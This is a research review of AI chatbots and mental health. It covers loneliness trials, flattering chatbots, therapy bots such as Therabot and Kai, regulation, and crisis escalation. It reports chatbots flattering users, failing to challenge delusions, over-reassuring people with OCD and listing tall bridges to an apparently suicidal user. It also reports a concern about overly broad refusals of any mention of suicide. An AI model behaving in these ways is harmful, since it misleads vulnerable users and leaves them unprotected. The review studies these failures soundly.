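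The researchers then followed 1,364 people for three weeks. They assigned each person to have 12 conversations with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to have no chatbot. The conversations were about questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among users of the flattering chatbot than among users of the neutral one. Users of the neutral chatbot felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points for users of the flattering one.

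People with the flattering chatbot were also less satisfied with their social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. They spent about as much time with others, and did not feel detectably less understood by them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that feeling understood by a chatbot without effort leads people to expect more of their friends. If so, the substitution hypothesis is wrong about how these users behaved over the three weeks, but they may be coming to prefer the chatbot in a way that would change their behaviour later.

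The difference in satisfaction is only a fifth of a point, on a measure the researchers labelled exploratory in advance. The group without a chatbot completed surveys only at the beginning and end, so the weekly satisfaction ratings compare one chatbot with another. They show an effect of flattery, but not whether a neutral chatbot helps or harms people's friendships.

Giving users a choice of chatbot might not help. In the fifth study, 54.6% of people most wanted to continue with the flattering version, and this preference held regardless of which problem they had discussed or which version they had tried first. People who chose it were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. In the three-week trial, the effects weren't concentrated among people with weak social ties, so strong ties did not seem to protect users.

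### Do lonely people turn to AI, or does AI make people lonely?

Most people who use AI for company do so for months or years, far longer than any of these trials lasted. Researchers can survey these users, but the results are hard to interpret because lonely people have more reason to seek out a companion. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a study of students who used an AI companion, 90% of whom were lonely, compared with 53% in similar student populations. That difference could exist even if the companion had helped every student who used it.

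Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year. When people used chatbots more for company, they tended to feel more emotionally isolated four months later. Isolation also predicted later increases in chatbot use, according to the Association for Psychological Science, so each may worsen the other.

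The evidence for harm came from a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not detectably make them feel less connected. Dunn thinks the broader measure reflects a self-image that is slow to change, which is reasonable, but answers to a single question also vary more by chance. Repeated surveys can't rule out a common cause, such as a break-up that leaves someone more isolated and leads them to use chatbots more. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

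Why people use a chatbot may matter more than how much they use it. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters. Those who used chatbots mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users, especially if they used them intensively or disclosed a lot about themselves. But among all users, more intensive use went with higher well-being.

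Only 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described their relationship with a chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner". The comparison by main reason therefore leaves many people who had a kind of chatbot companion out of the companionship group.

This survey can't show that companionship lowered anyone's well-being, because many of the users were probably unhappy before they opened the app. In the chat histories that 237 users donated, 61% of the conversations with the most self-disclosure involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts.

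Users with few friends or relatives to confide in were somewhat more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot. If the chatbot made up for what they lacked, the link between having few confidants and low well-being should have been weaker among people who used it for companionship. It was not. Zhang and colleagues did find that having more confidants went with a smaller gain in well-being among intensive users of any kind, and they regard this as consistent with substitution. However, the same statistical model also describes how well-being varies with intensity of use:

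difference in well-being per unit of intensity = 0.25 − 0.11 × number of confidants

Intensity of use and number of confidants are both measured in standard deviations from the average. The association between intensity and well-being is 0.36 for someone one standard deviation below average in confidants, and 0.14 for someone one standard deviation above. Intensive use went with higher well-being most strongly among people with few confidants, as we would expect if chatbots were a useful supplement for them. The data fit both interpretations equally well.

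A longer study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The researchers conclude that reduced contact mainly explains the link between chatbot use and lower well-being.

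The estimates suggest that in-person contact explains the smaller part of the link between intensity of AI use and lower well-being. The path through contact accounted for a difference of −0.02 standard deviations in well-being, and −0.06 remained after allowing for contact, though this remainder was not statistically significant.

The researchers also measured in-person contact only in the second survey, at the same time as current chatbot use and well-being, so they can't tell whether people withdrew because of the chatbot or turned to it after their social lives had shrunk. Of the original participants, 63% did not return for the second survey. Those who returned had started with lower well-being and less intensive chatbot use than those who dropped out, and statistical corrections can't account for differences the researchers didn't measure. Of the 439 who returned, 108 had stopped using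 Character.AI altogether, so intense engagement doesn't always last.

Zhang and colleagues point out that when someone turns to an AI instead of a friend, the friend loses a conversation too. Even a perfect survey of users would not measure this loss.

### Relief from loneliness

People feel less lonely after talking to a chatbot. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) asked people to spend 15 minutes chatting with an AI or another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, average loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 after the AI chat and from 38.4 to 31.3 after the human one. Loneliness rose among people who did nothing, and the small drop after YouTube could have been chance. Each group had only 37 to 58 people, partly because the researchers excluded about half of their recruits for failing comprehension checks. The results held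 when they included people who had failed the question that caused most of the exclusions.

In a longer experiment, people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week. Their loneliness averaged 36.6 before a conversation and 30.7 after it. The drop was largest on the first day and about the same size on each of the other six, so people must have lost much of the relief before the next conversation. Their loneliness also declined gradually over the week, but at least as fast in a comparison group that only answered surveys. The benefit is temporary, though it may still be worth having. The researchers didn't measure whether participants spent more or less time with other people.

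Trials that look for a lasting benefit have mostly failed to find one. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to chat with the companion Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ detectably in loneliness or social health, a measure that includes belonging and satisfaction with relationships. But with about 78 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.45 standard deviations, more than four times the effect on loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found.

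Replika users reported a greater desire for someone to talk to than the word-game group after one week and after two, but the difference had gone by the end of the trial. Talking to Replika may have encouraged them to seek out people or reminded them of what they lacked. Users who saw Replika as more humanlike also said it had helped their relationships more, but their social health scores were no better. A month after the trial, people were more likely to have kept playing the word games than to have kept using the chatbot, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*.

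Chatbots look less useful when compared with contact with another person. In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li (2025) studied 296 first-term university students. For two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, chatted with a supportive chatbot, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that the chatbot did no better than the journal.

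In the 15-minute experiment, by contrast, a chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as a person did. The results may differ because that person was a stranger whom the participant would probably never meet again, whereas two new students who text for a fortnight have time to become friends. Both students are also looking for friends, so the first term of university is an unusually good time to be paired with a stranger. An isolated person of 80 may have no similar chance to make a friend.

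Using a chatbot can also make people more likely to talk to each other. In an experiment by Maheshka, Folk and Dunn, described by the Association for Psychological Science, participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have with someone. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the other half talked to the AI about something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. This is direct evidence for the supplement hypothesis for this use of AI.

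### What fits together and what does not

Much of the disagreement comes from when researchers measure loneliness and what they compare the chatbot with. A chat can relieve loneliness soon afterwards but bring no benefit weeks later, and Kirk and colleagues found the same pattern for mood in their month-long trial. Talking to a chatbot can also relieve loneliness more than sitting alone for 15 minutes, but less than making a new friend.

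The kind of use probably matters too. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) distinguishes between the momentary relief of talking to something responsive and heavy, dependent use, which can displace human contact, especially for people who already lack support. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, proposes that the AI intensifies whatever emotional state the user is already in. That would explain why some users flourish and others withdraw, but it could explain almost any result unless researchers predict beforehand which users will do which.

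The findings on amount of use are harder to reconcile. If AI takes up time that people would otherwise spend with each other, the heaviest daily users should gain most by giving it up. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, the amount of daily use made no difference to the effect on loneliness. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more, perhaps because they had stopped asking other people for help years earlier. If people are slow to lose the habit of ringing friends, that might also explain why adding ten minutes of Replika a day changed so little in three weeks. But it doesn't explain why Fang and colleagues found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier.

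The results for human contact don't agree either. In one trial, people met others more often when they gave up AI, but in another, a flattering chatbot did not reduce the time its users spent with others. Both results could be correct, because the first trial removed a tool that people used mostly for work and information, while the second compared two styles of personal advice. If so, asking ChatGPT about a recipe or a work problem may displace more human contact than confiding in it does, although public concern has centred on confiding.

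Whether AI displaces human contact also depends on whether the user has anyone else to turn to. Participants who gave up ChatGPT could ask a relative or a colleague instead, but a housebound widower who lost his AI companion might have nobody to ask. None of these trials took AI companions away from severely lonely people, and Dunn says it is still unknown whether chatbots help or harm this group.

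## Can an AI stand in for professional care?

Some people bring chatbots problems that a therapist or doctor would otherwise treat. In a poll by KFF, a US health research organisation, 16% of adults said they had turned to AI for their mental health in the past year, according to WBUR's *Many people now trust AI with their feelings*. Much of a therapist's work looks like conversation, which chatbots are good at, but professional care also includes work that patients may hardly notice.

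### What care includes besides conversation

Suppose Dana tells her doctor that she is exhausted, sleeps badly and thinks her colleagues have turned against her. The doctor will ask about things she has not mentioned, such as alcohol, medication and thoughts of suicide. The doctor may also order a blood test, because an underactive thyroid can look like depression. If the diagnosis is depression, they agree on a treatment and a date to check whether it is working.

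| Element of care | What a clinician does | What a general-purpose assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Questions, observes and sometimes examines the patient | Can ask questions, but relies on what the user reports |
| Diagnosis | Names a condition and rules out others | Can suggest conditions, but cannot examine anyone |
| Treatment plan | Chooses a treatment and changes it if it fails | Can write a plan, but has no duty to follow it up |
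| Continuity | Follows the patient's progress over months | May remember earlier chats, but usually waits for the user to return |
| Confidentiality | Has a legal duty, with exceptions for danger | Depends mainly on the company's privacy policy |
| Supervision | Can discuss difficult cases with colleagues | Usually has no clinician reviewing its replies |
| Liability | Can lose a licence or face a negligence claim | Has no licence to lose, though users can try to sue the company |
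| Power to act | Can refer the patient, and in some professions prescribe or arrange admission | Can urge the user to seek these things |

Clinicians don't always provide everything on this list, and a rushed doctor may never ask about alcohol. More capable models could do better on some items, for example by asking better questions. But confidentiality, supervision, liability and the power to act depend on laws and institutions, so a more capable model would not provide them.

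The best evidence on assessment comes from *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 66 studies of general-purpose models. In its pooled analysis of comparable screening and diagnosis studies, GPT-4 detected 83% of people who had a condition and correctly cleared 77% of those who did not. If 100 people in every 1,000 have the condition, GPT-4 would flag 83 of them and 207 of the 900 who don't, so fewer than three in ten of the people it flagged would have the condition.

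That may be acceptable for a screening test, because a clinician then examines the people it flags. It is much worse for someone who treats the answer as a diagnosis. Results also varied so much between studies that GPT-4's detection rate in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 100%. Newer models may do better, but there were too few comparable studies of them to pool. Only seven of the 66 studies tested a model as events unfolded, while 37 used invented cases or simulations.

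### The case for AI support

The argument for AI support is strongest for people who would otherwise get no care. Only 23% of people with depression in rich countries, and 8% in poorer ones, receive minimally adequate treatment, according to figures cited in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026). Waiting times average more than three months. The United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

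A modest treatment could do a lot of good if it reached enough people. Of every 100 people with depression in a rich country, 77 lack adequate treatment. If a chatbot gave each of them a third of the benefit of adequate treatment, their combined benefit would slightly exceed that of the 23 who are treated adequately (77 ÷ 3 ≈ 26). This assumes that all 77 would use the chatbot, that it would harm no one and that none of the 23 would give up better care for it.

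Some of Anthropic's users turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional, but people also have other reasons. Kuta and colleagues note that some people want to handle their problems alone, and that people disclose more and fear judgement less when they believe they are talking to a computer. In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) studied 24 people who frequently used AI for emotional support. All of them mentioned convenience, and one said of the AI, "it's there whenever I'm in trouble".

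Few people seem to think AI is better than a therapist. *Why Some Seek AI, Others Seek Therapists* (2025) surveyed 1,155 people at a university and a nationally representative sample of 651 adults. Respondents expected therapists to offer more emotional support and more personal treatment, but saw AI as more affordable. The researcher interviewed in *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* (Powell, 2026) thinks AI may help make up for the shortage of clinicians, provided its advice is sound.

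### The Therabot trial

The best-known test of AI therapy used Therabot, a chatbot that Dartmouth College researchers had been developing since 2019. They trained it on dialogues that experts had written to represent cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people change unhelpful patterns of thought and behaviour. For *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin and colleagues recruited 210 US adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder.

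The researchers gave 106 people access to Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list for eight weeks. Therabot prompted its users to chat every day for the first four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four. They used it for about six hours on average.

After four weeks, depression scores on a scale from 0 to 27 had fallen by 6.13 points among Therabot users and 2.63 points among people on the waiting list, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). Therabot users also improved more on anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms, and all three differences remained at eight weeks.

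Dartmouth emphasised a 51% average reduction in depression symptoms in its announcement, but that figure includes improvement that would have happened anyway. At four weeks, people on the waiting list had improved 43% as much as the Therabot group, so the 3.5-point difference between the groups is a better estimate of the benefit. Even this may be too high, because participants reported their own symptoms and knew whether they had been given Therabot.

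Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, called the results comparable to those of the best outpatient therapy. But the trial had no group that saw a therapist, so he was comparing its participants with patients in other studies, who may have differed from them. Participants also reported a working bond with Therabot about as strong as the one outpatients report with their therapists. That suggests they found it credible, but people can feel understood by an adviser who gives poor advice.

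During the trial, human staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. That is about one intervention for every 900 messages from users, or one for every four people with access. At that rate, a service with 100,000 similar users would need about 26,000 interventions in eight weeks. The trial tested a chatbot with clinical backup, so its results don't show that the chatbot would be safe alone. Michael Heinz, the first author, said that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health".

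### Newer trials of purpose-built tools

A larger trial tested Kai, an emotional-support platform used through a messaging app. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026), Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli university students to Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. On a 21-point anxiety scale, Kai's users improved by 2.17 points more than the therapy group and 2.15 points more than the waiting list. Among students who began with clinical levels of anxiety, 57.9% of Kai's users had fallen below that level by the end, compared with 14.4% after group therapy and 9.8% on the waiting list, according to ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI anxiety matches group therapy outcomes*.

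Kai reduced anxiety more than group therapy did, but its lead over the waiting list was almost the same, so group therapy in this trial reduced average anxiety scores no more than waiting did. The comparison therefore doesn't show how Kai would fare against effective therapy, particularly one-to-one therapy.

Kai also reduced depression by about two points more than waiting, but did not help with post-traumatic stress disorder. Reichman University's *Therapy at your fingertips* reports that 61% of users stayed engaged for the full 12 weeks. Like Therabot, Kai had human support. When the software detected signs of acute risk, it alerted a team that was on call day and night. The researchers see such tools as an addition to treatment or an early form of help, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI may help reduce anxiety in young adults*.

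Pooled trial results are less encouraging. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials of generative AI. On average, the AI reduced depression by 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move a typical participant from the 50th percentile of depression scores to about the 42nd, but a more cautious calculation of the uncertainty could not rule out zero effect. The effect on anxiety was smaller, at 0.14 standard deviations, and could also be due to chance. Fourteen of the trials had a high risk of bias, and only two had a low risk.

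Another meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, covered only chatbots that deliver CBT. It found a larger benefit for depression (0.40 standard deviations, from ten studies) but almost none for anxiety (0.03, from eight). Kai's large effect on anxiety is therefore unusual, and another team should try to reproduce it before health services rely on it.

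It is also unclear how long any benefit lasts. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites an earlier review that found no substantial effects on depression or anxiety after three months. It also cites a review that found only 16% of chatbot interventions built on language models had been rigorously tested for efficacy. Results also differ between groups of patients. *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) reports that a chatbot did not help with anxiety or depression around the time of birth.

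AI may do better when it handles a small part of a treatment that already works. Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) describes a study of social anxiety, for which therapist-supported internet CBT is well established. Participants expected to improve more with human feedback, but their social anxiety fell almost as much with AI feedback. AI could save therapists time this way without assessing patients or deciding how to treat them.

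### Does a general assistant work as therapy?

Kuta and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons between a therapy app and a general-purpose assistant. They asked some adults to complete nine sessions over three weeks with the app, ChatMind, which guides users towards small, practical solutions. Others had nine conversations with ChatGPT, mostly running GPT-4o, about whatever was bothering them. A third group got no intervention. The analysis covered 147 people, none of whom was in psychiatric treatment.

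Compared with no intervention, ChatMind lowered scores on one depression scale by 0.47 standard deviations and ChatGPT by 0.44. Neither clearly improved anxiety, well-being or scores on a second depression scale. Among ChatGPT users, 62% finished all their sessions, compared with 39% of ChatMind users.

The trial was too small to show that the two products work equally well. Both groups also knew they were getting something the third group was not, and simply spending time on a problem may help. Luettgau and colleagues' larger trial gives some reason to suspect this, because people who discussed personal problems with GPT-4o ended up no better off than people who chatted with it about hobbies.

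Still, a chatbot designed for therapy isn't necessarily better than ChatGPT. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* cites an earlier comparison in which general-purpose models corrected biased thinking better than therapeutic chatbots on 67% of the dimensions tested. The advantage of a purpose-built tool may come more from being tested in a trial and monitored by staff than from how it converses.

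### How chatbots fail patients

In 2025, Jared Moore and colleagues ran an influential early test of chatbots as therapists. They first gave models descriptions of people with mental illnesses and asked, for example, how willing the models would be to work closely with each person. Their answers showed more stigma towards people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence than towards people with depression. This is an indirect measure, since a model could show stigma on a questionnaire and still respond kindly to a user with schizophrenia. But if the same stigma appeared in conversation, it could discourage someone from seeking treatment.

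The researchers then tested how chatbots responded to symptoms. When a user claimed to be dead, some models failed to challenge the delusion. A therapist can acknowledge how frightening such an experience is without confirming the delusion. Volpato and colleagues warn that sycophancy can reinforce stigma and self-deception and leave vulnerable users unprotected.

Chatbots can also reinforce more ordinary symptoms. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often ask for reassurance, for example that they really did lock the door. Reassurance brings brief relief but tends to keep the cycle going, so therapists help patients manage without it, whereas a chatbot can answer the same question fifty times a night. *Embodied Empathy* (2026) cites a comparison by Scholich and colleagues in which therapists asked further questions to draw people out, while general-purpose chatbots reassured them too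 much and gave advice too early.

Chatbots often miss risk because they fail to connect two pieces of information. In the best-known example from the 2025 study, a user said they had just lost their job and asked which bridges in New York were taller than 25 metres. Some chatbots expressed sympathy and then listed bridges. Each half of the message is harmless by itself, but a clinician would recognise a possible suicide plan in the two together.

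A model that responds well at first may do worse later in a long conversation. In *DelusionEval*, models handled delusions and suicidal thoughts worse as the conversation history grew. Following up is a large part of what therapists do, and *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* reports that leading models had substantial gaps in clinical consistency and safety, particularly when a case required follow-up over several turns.

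Evaluations published in 2026 are more favourable to the models in some respects. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes how researchers scored a chatbot's sessions on a scale meant for human therapists. The chatbot showed a lot of empathy but struggled to adapt CBT techniques to the individual.

In general medicine, 16 physicians reviewed 888 chatbot answers to realistic patient questions, according to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026). They judged 21.6% of Claude's answers problematic and 5% unsafe. Llama had the highest share of problematic answers, at 43.2%, and the physicians judged 13.5% of GPT-4o's answers unsafe. Such tests take months to design, grade and publish, so companies have usually replaced the models by the time the results appear. GPT-5.4's results in *DelusionEval* suggest that newer models can be considerably safer,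 though far from faultless.

These failure rates don't measure how many patients come to harm. SmarterArticles describes a review of 119 papers on the subject. The review listed 22 kinds of harm to mental health but found it was still unclear how often problems such as sycophancy occur and how they affect users. Human therapists make mistakes too, and few evaluations give them the same test.

### Do people leave care because of AI?

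AI could lead people to delay, reduce or avoid professional care, but it could also encourage them to seek care or support them between appointments. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda et al., 2026), the most direct survey on this question, covered 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49 in October 2025. About 35% said they used AI for mental health support in a typical week.

Of these AI users, 511 had seen a mental health professional. The researchers asked them how their visits had changed since they began using AI.

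| Group | People | Fewer visits | About the same | More visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All who had ever seen a professional | 511 | 28.4% | 57.3% | 14.3% |
| Currently seeing one | 172 | 15.7% | 58.7% | 25.6% |
| Saw one only in the past | 339 | 34.8% | 56.6% | 8.6% |
| Heavy AI users | 83 | 50.6% | 37.3% | 12.0% |

Twice as many people reported fewer visits as reported more. AI replacing some care could explain this, but people also stop therapy because they get better, lose their insurance or dislike the therapist. The researchers didn't ask people who never used AI how their visits had changed, so there is no normal rate of decline for comparison.

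The results for current and former patients are hard to interpret because leaving therapy moves a person from one group to the other. Former patients include everyone who left therapy after starting to use AI, whatever the reason, so many of them were bound to report fewer visits. Current patients exclude all of those people, which makes AI look more compatible with care than it may be. Heavy users are the most worrying group, but some of them may use AI heavily because they lost a therapist.

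About 80% of survey respondents who used AI for mental health in a typical week had seen a professional, compared with 65% of those who did not (calculated from the published counts). Many people therefore seem to use both, either together or one after the other. Several of the young adults Chen and Hiniker interviewed described their AI companions as a complement to formal treatment.

The survey leaves out people who have never seen a therapist and put off a first appointment because talking to ChatGPT makes them feel a little better. They have no earlier visits to compare. Even real relief could harm them if it delayed treatment for a worsening illness, but it could also be a good outcome if the problem was passing and needed no treatment.

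People in severe distress are especially likely to turn to AI for support. In an Israeli survey of 584 AI users, nearly a third had sought support from AI, compared with 47.0% of those in severe distress (*AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, *Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking*, 2026). Distress was the main predictor of seeking support from AI. People who tend to avoid closeness with others were less likely to do so, even when distressed.

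In *בסקר ישראלי, 47% ממשתמשי הבינה המלאכותית שדיווחו על מצוקה קשה פנו אליה*, בליזובסקי (2026) reports that 47% of AI users in severe distress had sought support from AI at least once. The figure covers only AI users, so it doesn't mean that nearly half of all severely distressed people seek help from AI. A survey taken at one time also can't show whether AI relieved people's distress or made it worse, or whether they would otherwise have called a doctor. The most likely explanation for the pattern is that people who feel worse look for help in more places.

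There is even less evidence that AI leads people into care. Anthropic did not design Claude to provide professional care and says that Claude recommends human guidance when the stakes are high, but transcripts don't show who followed the recommendation. People mentioned having sought support elsewhere in 22% of the conversations about personal guidance, but that includes support from friends and websites as well as professionals. Medical Dialogues' *Conversational AI platform provides Modest Mental Health Benefits in Students* reports that the Kai trial did not fully assess use of other services. A better test would give a chatbot to a random half of the people on a clinic's waiting list and count how many in each half turned up for treatment.

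### What the law allows

An Illinois law that took effect in August 2025, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, bars anyone from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling, but may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations or make treatment decisions independently. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Nevada also restricted AI therapy that year. Utah allowed mental health chatbots but required them to disclose that they are AI and limited what companies could do with users' data.

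The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease. An app that claims to treat depression falls under these rules, but one that promises to help people relax may count as a general wellness product, which the agency largely leaves alone. In November 2025 an FDA advisory committee discussed how the agency should evaluate therapy chatbots that use generative AI. The agency had not authorised any at that time.

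This approach gives companies a reason to avoid medical claims. A company must produce evidence if it says its chatbot treats depression, but it can offer the same users "support" without a trial. Woebot, one of the earliest therapy chatbots, closed its app in June 2025, and its founder blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements.

Professional bodies have mostly advised people to use AI alongside professional care. In a November 2025 health advisory, the American Psychological Association warned against relying on chatbots and wellness apps in place of a qualified professional, and said these tools lacked adequate evidence and regulation. Leung and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support routine unsupervised use of general-purpose models for diagnosis, risk assessment, crisis response or therapy.

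Critics of bans on AI therapy object that many people would otherwise get no help. A person in rural Illinois with a four-month wait gains nothing from a rule that only a licensed therapist may treat them. Supporters can reply that an ineffective treatment is worse than none if it persuades people to stop looking for a better one, and that states have long barred unlicensed people from selling therapy despite the shortage of therapists. Both arguments depend on how far AI displaces professional care, which nobody has yet established.

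A more immediate weakness of the Illinois law is that it targets products offered as therapy and exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, while most people who seek emotional support from AI use general-purpose assistants. It could therefore block a tool like Therabot, which has been tested in a randomised trial and has staff ready to step in, while still allowing people to turn to ChatGPT. Illinois could instead license therapy chatbots that have passed a trial and have clinicians on call. That would give people a safer option than a ban does, although it would not improve the assistants they already use.

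## What should an AI do when a user is in crisis?

Some people who turn to a general-purpose assistant for support will be in danger, usually with no clinician watching. Crisis escalation is the series of steps a system takes to recognise acute danger and bring in a helpline, a trusted person, a clinician or an emergency service. A chatbot takes the early steps within the conversation, but the later ones involve other people and do more harm if the alarm is false.

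### From the first sign to outside help

The chatbot first has to detect the danger. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) describes warning signs identified by an expert group that the American Association of Suicidology convened. The group advised getting immediate help if someone threatens suicide, and contacting a mental health professional for signs such as hopelessness, withdrawal or changes in sleep. Users may mention these milder signs one at a time while asking about something else, so the chatbot has to consider them together. Companies also use classifiers, separate programs that score messages for risk. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledged that the company's classifier sometimes underestimated how serious a message was.

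People, too, find it hard to pinpoint when the risk begins. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), annotators placed it at the same turn in only 61.3% of conversations. They and the software under test agreed almost perfectly on the more important question of whether a conversation contained risk at all.

A chatbot that suspects someone is thinking about suicide can ask them directly. Dazzi and colleagues reviewed the research in 2014 and found no significant rise in suicidal thoughts among people who had been asked. But the user chooses what to disclose, and even trained staff can underestimate the risk. Peart and colleagues cite figures on 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk.

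A chatbot should refuse to help a user self-harm. The company decides what its model refuses, and it can set the limits too strictly or too loosely. Ateev Mehrotra, a professor of public health at Brown University, warned in Fortune (2025) that cautious lawyers might want a chatbot to refuse any question containing the word "suicide". The chatbot would then refuse to answer someone trying to say how they feel, or a mother worried about her son.

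After refusing, the chatbot should stay supportive, because a cold response can put people off seeking help anywhere. Peart and colleagues cite research in which women described withdrawing from further help after a doctor was dismissive. But support can keep someone talking to the chatbot when they should be talking to a person. In another study they cite, 14% of models' responses encouraged users who had disclosed signs of suicide risk to continue the conversation. Some of this encouragement may be good practice, since a helpline worker also stays on the line until help arrives, but the chatbot may not have called for help.

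The usual next step is to offer a helpline and let the user decide whether to call. The chatbot may give a number for the wrong country, or repeat one the user has already decided not to call.

Involving a trusted contact takes part of the decision away from the user. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult user nominate another adult, who has a week to accept. If monitoring software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and offers ways to approach that person first. A small team of trained reviewers then decides whether to send a notice, and aims to do so in under an hour. The notice gives the general reason for concern and asks the contact to check in, but includes no part of the conversation.

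This design respects the user's choices, but it doesn't help people who never set it up, and those with nobody to nominate may need it most. An hour can also be too long to wait in an emergency, and the contact may be asleep.

Calling an emergency service is the most intrusive step. A doctor who thinks a patient is at high risk can have them temporarily held against their will. Mehrotra said that in such cases "my responsibility is to intervene", and pointed out that chatbots have no such responsibility. A company may not know where the user is. In August 2025 OpenAI's stated policy was not to refer self-harm cases to the police, because ChatGPT conversations are so private. The next month it said it would try to contact the parents of a user under 18 who was in imminent danger, and would contact the authorities if it couldn't reach them.

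### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate detector will mostly flag people who are not in crisis, because crises are rare. In an invented example, 1,000 of 1 million conversations involve a crisis. A detector with a sensitivity of 95% flags 95% of those crises, or 950. If its specificity is 99%, it correctly passes over 99% of the other 999,000 conversations but wrongly flags the remaining 1%, or 9,990.

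share of flags that are right = 950 ÷ (950 + 9,990) ≈ 8.7%

There are about 10.5 false alarms for every true one. Acting on every flag therefore does more good than harm only if the benefit to a person in crisis is more than 10.5 times the harm to a person who isn't. A kind question about how someone is feeling easily meets this condition, since a needless one causes only a moment's annoyance, but sending a police officer to their door may well not.

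Human review can make a more intrusive step easier to justify by removing false alarms. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of the true crises among the flagged conversations and correctly dismiss 95% of the false alarms. They pass on 855 true crises and about 500 false alarms, so about 63% of the remaining flags are correct. But they also dismiss 95 people who were in danger, in addition to the 50 the detector missed. Reading all 10,940 flagged conversations would take more than 900 hours at five minutes each.

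Reviewers dismiss some real crises, so the mild steps should not depend on their decision. The AI should ask every flagged user a direct question and give them a helpline number, even if reviewers go on to reject the flag.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says the company has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of dangerous conversations, and compares the problem to screening for a rare disease. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of the therapy chatbot Ash, the instructions for an AI judge call false alarms "deeply harmful" and ask it to separate people who are distressed from those who are suicidal but say so indirectly.

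### What OpenAI counted, and what it changed

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. With roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, that was about 1.2 million people. About 0.07%, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added. OpenAI warned that the estimates might change significantly as its methods improved, because small differences in measurement greatly affect estimates of such rare cases.

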